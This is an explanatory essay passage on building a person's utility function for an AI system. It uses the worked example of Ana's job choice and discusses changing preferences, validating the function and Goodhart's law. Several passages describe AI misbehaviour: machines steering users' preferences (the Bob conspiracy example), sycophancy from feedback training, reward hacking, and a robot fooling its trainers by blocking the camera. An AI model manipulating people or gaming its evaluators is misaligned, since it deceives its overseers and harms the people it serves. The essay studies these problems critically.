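An average over past months leaves out Ana's future preferences, and she may have to live with her choice for decades. In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person should choose using a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, along with her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

This example uses only two selves, Ana now and Ana in ten years. If she drops the salary judgement, her present utilities for the three posts are 6, 2 and 0. The example assumes that in ten years, with a family to support, she will value them at 1, 5 and 6, whichever post she takes.

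| | Ana now | Ana in ten years | Average with 0.4 on the future | With 0.6 | With 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Teaching | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Corporate | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Each of the three weightings puts a different post first. At a weight of 0.6, teaching comes first even though it is neither self's favorite, because neither minds it very much.

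The two sets of utilities also need a common scale, as Ana's scores for interest and pay did. Doubling the future Ana's numbers would put teaching first even if the future had a weight of 0.4. Teaching would score 5.2, the corporate post 4.8 and research 4.4. To set the scale, the builder could look for something that matters equally to both selves, such as avoiding an hour of the same toothache, and rescale the utilities so that it has the same value for both.

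The weights are harder to justify. A future self who shares most of Ana's memories and values seems to deserve more weight than one who shares few of them. Past selves may deserve some weight too, since it seems ungrateful to ignore what Ana wanted when she gave up her evenings for years to qualify as a researcher. These considerations don't determine an exact weight, such as 0.4 rather than 0.6.

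The choice may also change Ana's future preferences. Suppose that after ten years in the corporate post she would rate it 10, because the job had changed her tastes, while after ten years in research she would rate research only 4. If her future ratings have a weight of 0.4, research wins by 5.2 to 4. If they have a weight of 0.6, the corporate post wins by 6 to 4.8, although the present Ana likes it least. If a machine is helping her choose, a large weight on her future ratings rewards it for making her easier to satisfy.

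### When a machine changes the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the usual model of decisions over time by letting the person's reward function change from one step to the next, partly because of what the machine does. The same event then gets a different score depending on which version of the person judges it.

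In one example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 now, but at +100 each time once he became a conspiracy theorist. If the machine adds up his reactions as they occur, showing him the theories three times gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. The machine will therefore convert him, although he would never have agreed to it at the start.

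Judging everything by the person's original preferences can also go wrong. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A machine that serves his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now scores every step at −10.

The researchers compare eight objectives that a designer could give the machine.

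| Objective | Whose preferences decide | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the machine for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or leave someone like Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course |
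| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine must not alter how they develop | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable and doesn't rule out influence |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

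Carroll and colleagues match several of these objectives with existing methods. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the final-reward objective, since people judge each answer after reading it. This may help explain why these models produce answers that flatter users. Armstrong's synthesised function, built once and then followed, would work like the initial-reward objective.

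Stopping the machine from planning far ahead prevents some kinds of influence. The machine can't carry out a ten-step scheme if it looks only five steps ahead, and a scheme whose benefits come late is no longer worthwhile. But a short horizon also leaves long-term harm out of the machine's planning. Clickbait pleases a reader for a moment but makes her trust the site less afterwards, so a machine that considers only the next click will choose it.

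ParetoUD is the researchers' own attempt at a cautious rule. A plan is acceptable only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. The machine then chooses an acceptable plan such that no other acceptable plan is better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose that finding Ana a better-paid research post is worth 3 to her present self and 2 to a future self who cares more about money. Reminding her of application deadlines is worth 1 to each, and steering her into corporate life is worth −4 to her present self and 6 to her future self. The rule excludes the steering and picks the better-paid post. For Bob, any plan that shows him conspiracy theories is worse to his present self than the machine doing nothing, so the machine has to leave him alone.

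That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe someone who hates his first piano lesson and would later be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues stress that a different story can make the influence look desirable without any change to the mathematics. They conclude that designers must choose between a machine that is safe but may do very little and one that depends on the designers' judgement about which influences are acceptable. Their examples are tiny and assume that everyone knows how the person's preferences will develop. They point out that this makes the difficulty more serious, because it remains even with perfect information.

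### A person who wants to go on changing

Many people don't want their present values to be final. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences each year might not fix this, because the chatbot may already have made him content to stay as he is.

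A principle can also come to cover more than the people who wrote it intended. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong traced a fairly straight line from the American declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. Suppose a signatory had owned a machine that served his utility function of 1776. If the function recorded only his opinions about who should vote, the machine would have opposed the suffragettes. If it also gave a large weight to his wish to accept whatever good arguments showed the principle to imply, the machine might have supported them, even though this would have astonished him.

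Ana's builder could include such a wish in her function, but it must specify which changes count. If any change counts, the machine can gain by steering her. If only the changes she would have undergone without the machine count, it can't gain by steering her, but it also gets no credit for teaching her something that improves her judgement. Her objections to particular methods, such as carefully chosen adverts, could help separate what Franklin and colleagues call permissible preference change from manipulation. The builder could then update her function each year and leave out changes caused by influences she had rejected in advance. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, and that letting people score the changes themselves may be useful.

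Ana may eventually want to change the rules for change themselves. At 30, she might say that no argument should ever make her indifferent to the suffering of strangers. At 50, after twenty years of reading and discussion that she had explicitly allowed, she might be indifferent and want the rule removed. A fixed function would keep the rule against her current wishes, while a freely revisable one would discard what she once cared about most. Pettigrew's proposal allows giving the younger Ana some weight, which would let her influence the result but not veto the change, and she may have intended the rule to be a veto.

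## Checking the finished function

With her wish about salary included, Ana's function gives research 3 and each of the other two posts 0. The builder has no true function to compare it with, so he has to look for failures. He can recalculate it with other rules, use it to predict answers she gave that he didn't use to build it, search for disastrous outcomes that it ranks highly, and show it to Ana.

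### Changing the rule

The table shows the utilities from three of the rules, with teaching always at 0.

| Rule | Without her wish | With her wish |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares | Corporate 2.15, research 1.92, teaching 0 | Research 3, teaching 0, corporate 0 |
| Unweighted least squares | Corporate 1, research 1, teaching 0 | Research 1.67, corporate 0.33, teaching 0 |
| Deleting the weakest judgement | Corporate 7, research 4, teaching 0 | Research 4, teaching 0, corporate −2 |

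Research beats teaching in all six results. Without the wish, the corporate post's lead over research varies from 0 to 3, so its first place fails the check. With the wish, research comes first under every rule, but second place depends on the rule. The builder can therefore tell a machine to accept the research post, but if that post becomes unavailable, the machine should ask Ana before choosing between the other two.

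The rules all use the same strengths, so they could all be wrong together. To test this, the builder can change one strength at a time, raising or lowering it by one point, for each of Ana's three judgements and for her wish. Both versions of least squares keep research first in all eight cases. Deletion gives no clear winner in three of them, because two judgements tie for weakest and deleting one of the two puts the corporate post first.

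Armstrong's standard is looser. He hopes only that every version of the method will avoid disaster. That makes sense for a machine that could reshape the world, but it doesn't help Ana, since none of her posts is a disaster. Armstrong also suggests running the procedure in complicated toy settings to see whether it does what its designers expect.

### Predicting answers held back from the fit

The builder can also leave some of Ana's comparisons out of the calculation and see whether the function predicts them. Her original three answers are no use for this because they form a cycle, so any two of them imply the opposite of the third.

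He needs more answers. Ten jobs make 45 pairs, so he could fit the function to his answers on 36 and use it to predict the other nine. The function fails if it does no better than guessing, or if the pairs it gets wrong share a feature, such as a job with a large salary. He shouldn't expect a perfect score. The students who reconsidered their retirement choices gave the same final answer in both sessions about 72% of the time. Someone who gives her usual answer 83% of the time, and otherwise the opposite, would give the same answer twice at about that rate (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72). Even the best function would then predict only 83% of her answers.

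Ana's wish complicates the test because the finished function is meant to differ from some of her answers. For example, it ranks research above the corporate post, although she said the opposite. The builder should use her ordinary answers to test the function as it was before he applied her wish. He could test the finished function by asking her to compare job descriptions that leave out the salary.

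Charlie Steiner, who wrote a response to Armstrong's research agenda, doubts that accurate prediction is enough to find someone's values. A machine scored only on prediction will tend to describe people in ever finer detail, below the level at which they have values. Suppose Ana wants to be healthy. Describing her as wanting to keep her organs as they are might predict her choices just as well today. But if technology allowed it, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse. A reader replied that learning to generalise correctly is a central problem in all machine learning, and that the machine could ask about cases where its candidate generalisations disagree. Steiner worried that people answer questions about such remote cases badly, sometimes to protect their self-image.

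A function can also predict a person's comparisons well and still lead to bad choices. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training AI systems with human feedback, calls accuracy on people's comparisons "a proxy for a proxy", because what matters is how the system behaves when it optimizes for the resulting scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question.

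| Answer | How often it occurs | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw pairs of different answers at these frequencies, the better one has the higher score 92% of the time, because most pairs consist of A and B. But a system that maximizes the score will always choose C, the worst of the three.

### Searching for disasters

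The builder should search for the outcomes that the function ranks highest. The function fails if Ana would call any of them a disaster.

Armstrong admits that any function a real machine could compute would probably differ a lot from the ideal one, which depends on millions of judgements that nobody has made. He argues that the computed function would still avoid terrible outcomes. For example, a machine might consider ending all meaningful contact between people because contact sometimes hurts and people dislike pain, but most people also have preferences that rule out total loneliness. We can easily recognize this, so a very intelligent machine could too, and would include those preferences. Similarly, someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth might combine badly and imply that everyone should die, but a strong preference against killing everyone would counteract this.

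One reader objected that Armstrong seemed to be describing a procedure that produces a function and a separate machine that maximises it, so the machine's intelligence couldn't correct mistakes in the procedure. Armstrong replied that he would give the machine the definition of the ideal function and a list of valid ways to approximate it. This reply works only if the machine aims at the definition. A machine that aims at a finished table of numbers has no reason to correct numbers that misrepresent Ana, however well it understands her.

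He also keeps some safeguards outside the function, because he thinks some fears don't fit into partial preferences. One is the fear of a world that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but isn't. The designers could check the function against a short list of such criteria, or give someone a final veto. These safeguards make sense when a mistake would do much more harm than perfection would do good.

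### Goodhart's law

The main objection to Armstrong's argument is that a powerful machine will search for the places where the function is wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

In the simplest model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a score is the true value plus random error. Suppose a machine scores 1,000 jobs for Ana, and both the jobs' true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top-scoring job's lead in score over a typical job is error, so Ana will be disappointed with the job, though it will still be a good one.

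The danger comes from rare, very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as large errors become more common relative to large differences in true value, extra optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst case, the expected true value falls without limit. A function that is safe for a weak machine to use can therefore be worthless when a stronger one uses it. Suppose one job in a million has a score that is too high by 1,000 points. A search of a thousand jobs will almost certainly miss these errors, but a search of ten million will almost certainly choose a job with one.

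Leaving something out of the function causes damage in a different way. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that we can put in Ana's terms. Suppose she cares equally about interesting work, x, and time with friends, y. Her life is worth x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the possible lives are those with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best life has x = y = 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the builder leaves her friends (y) out of the function, the machine maximises x alone and gives her x = 4.25 and y = 0. Her total falls from 6 to 4.25 if she started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if she started with 2 of each.

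Neth builds on a theorem that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020. If every feature uses up some of a limited resource, maximising a function pushes every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. As long as an omitted feature is above that level, the machine can cut it further and use the freed resource to raise its score. Neth adds that the result is worse than doing nothing if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today and any world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. For many people, friendship meets that condition. The theorem covers only the final outcome, so it doesn't show how soon things start to get worse.

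Armstrong has a partial answer, because his method is meant to leave nothing out. Suppose the builder includes Ana's friends but counts interesting work twice. The machine then chooses x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, a total of 6.47. The wrong weight lowers her total by only 0.17, while forgetting her friends lowers it by 2.40. This supports his reluctance to drop any preference, even a weak one. However, the wrong weight does so little harm here because each extra unit of interest costs twice as much as the last. If the cost per unit never rose, a small error in the weights could make the machine give up one feature entirely.

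Armstrong's method can't include a preference that no question has uncovered, and it gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations. A powerful machine is likely to produce such situations, so the judgements that ought to stop it may be among those given less weight. Armstrong also suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations. That would deter a machine with little to gain from them, but not one whose function overvalued them by 1,000 points.

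*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that any fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the machine pursuing it is capable enough. The paper compares two robots. One acts at random and falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal, so it rearranges the world into something almost nobody would want. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. Under the paper's conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the designer to supply an impractical amount of information about what she wants.

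A thousand yes-or-no answers from Ana provide at most a thousand bits of information, and predicting her other answers from those adds no more. A machine that could examine her brain would have far more information. The conclusion also depends on nearly all the outcomes of an arbitrary goal being much worse than the present. That is plausible for a machine that can rebuild the world, but not for one that can only accept job offers. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount makes the results valuable as well as safe.

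Experiments show the milder version of the problem. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how performance on the true goal falls when a program optimises an imperfect reward beyond a critical point. Neth notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in 2023 with a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation moves a system towards kinds of output that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the scores are least reliable.

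### Replies to Goodhart's law

Armstrong replies that maximising an approximate function is safe if the machine properly accounts for its uncertainty about the function, though he acknowledges that others dispute this. Ana's builder could have the machine use several candidate functions and avoid any outcome that one of them rates very badly. This protects her from errors that only some of the candidates make, so it wouldn't help if they all left out her friends.

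One of the three other remedies Neth considers is to make sure that the machine's preferences satisfy the usual axioms, but preferences that favor killing everyone can satisfy them too. So making Ana's preferences consistent does not by itself make the resulting function safe.

Another remedy is to keep changing which features the function includes, so that it always covers the ones that matter most and least at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can reach the best outcome, but the builder must measure how much each feature matters, which requires already knowing the true function.

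The last check is to stop the machine if things get worse. This suits a machine acting for Ana better than one acting for a whole country, because she can probably tell whether her life is going well. But she may not notice for years that she is losing her friends, and a bad year might have nothing to do with the machine. The check also works only if the machine lets her switch it off.

Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart*, rejects the idea that a person has one true set of values that the function could miss. Several descriptions of what Ana wants may fit her equally well. On this view, Goodhart's law means that an outcome chosen because it is extremely good on one description will often be bad on others. The target is then a region covering all the reasonable descriptions, which is much easier to hit than a single point. Steiner would have a machine avoid outcomes on which the descriptions disagree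 wildly. He thinks this would rule out nothing wonderful, because the idea of human preferences breaks down for such outcomes.

One reader objected that if Goodhart's law makes it dangerous to approximate true values that exist, the danger should be greater when there are none. I think the objection is right about the danger, but the builder can still follow Steiner's advice without settling whether Ana has true values. A more practical difficulty is that the future will differ from the past, so sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar.

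### Showing Ana the result

If Ana thinks the function is wrong, she may be able to say where. For example, her wish about salary might deserve a strength of 1 instead of 2. With that correction, weighted least squares ranks the corporate post above teaching, which also settles second place. The builder should test the new function on fresh comparisons, because if he keeps adjusting it until she likes the ranking, it may only record that ranking.

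Ana may instead reject the function because it came from a machine, as Armstrong expects many people would. He compares this to caring about how one wins a game as well as whether one wins. She might not object to the ranking itself but still resent having it imposed on her.

If so, involving Ana in building the function would help. Armstrong credits this suggestion to Tim Genewein, and imagines a machine that makes a first version and refines it with the person. The builder could let Ana adjust any strength and immediately see how the ranking changes.

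Armstrong adds that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the machine to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people change the function when they object. The reader argued that people might learn over time that changing it on a whim didn't serve them well, but if they discovered the manipulation, they would trust the machine less and rebel more.

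The reader was right, and there are other reasons to reject the suggestion. Ana's approval is evidence about the function only if the machine didn't produce that approval. Armstrong's condition is that we already know the function is safe, but showing it to Ana is one of the few ways to find out. The suggestion also conflicts with his own work on learning processes that a machine can't influence. Approval can mislead even without steering. *Goodhart* mentions an experiment in which a robot being trained to pick up a ball fooled its trainers by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

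### Doubts about the method and the form of the function

Steiner likes Armstrong's outline more than most proposals of its kind, but thinks it has too many parts designed by hand. He notes that researchers in image recognition once wrote detailed rules about what to look for, but much larger models with far fewer rules did better. He also compares the outline to a blueprint for a dam by someone who hasn't yet studied water or steel. He thinks we should first learn how a machine could recognise preferences at all. Another reader pointed out that people might not be able to understand a large model of their preferences, which would make it harder for them to accept the result.

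Steiner's sharpest criticism concerns meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so each extra level of meta-preferences makes him trust the result less. The man whose wish to care only about serious things wipes out all his small pleasures is an example of what Steiner fears. He thinks Armstrong's method needs meta-preferences only because it collects brief, separate judgements and has no overall model of the person to make them fit together. But a machine with such a model would still have to decide what to do about Ana's wish. Steiner also wants people to have a say in how machines model them, so he needs meta-preferences too.

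Several readers doubted that the result should be a utility function. One agreed that we need some formal way to combine preferences, but gave an example that is hard to express as a function of outcomes. Suppose we want a robot that accepts correction, and we have a test that scores how a robot makes decisions. To turn this test into a utility function, we have to work out which decision process each possible world contains and convert its score into utility. Either step can introduce errors, which a very capable robot might exploit. The same reader conceded that judging whole histories of the world might be what keeps a goal stable as a machine becomes more intelligent.

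Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers usually describe the danger of an AI system with the wrong goals as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one people intended. If people have no such function, researchers need to replace that description too. One of Armstrong's readers thought that people don't have preferences in the usual sense, only positive and negative reactions to their own mental actions, which preferences roughly summarize.

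Another reader thought the hard part was deciding which part of a physical system has preferences and what it means for it to have them, and that combining the preferences was easy by comparison. Once we can answer those questions, we may not need a separate step to combine them. Ana's table avoids this difficulty only because it starts with her own statements of what she prefers.
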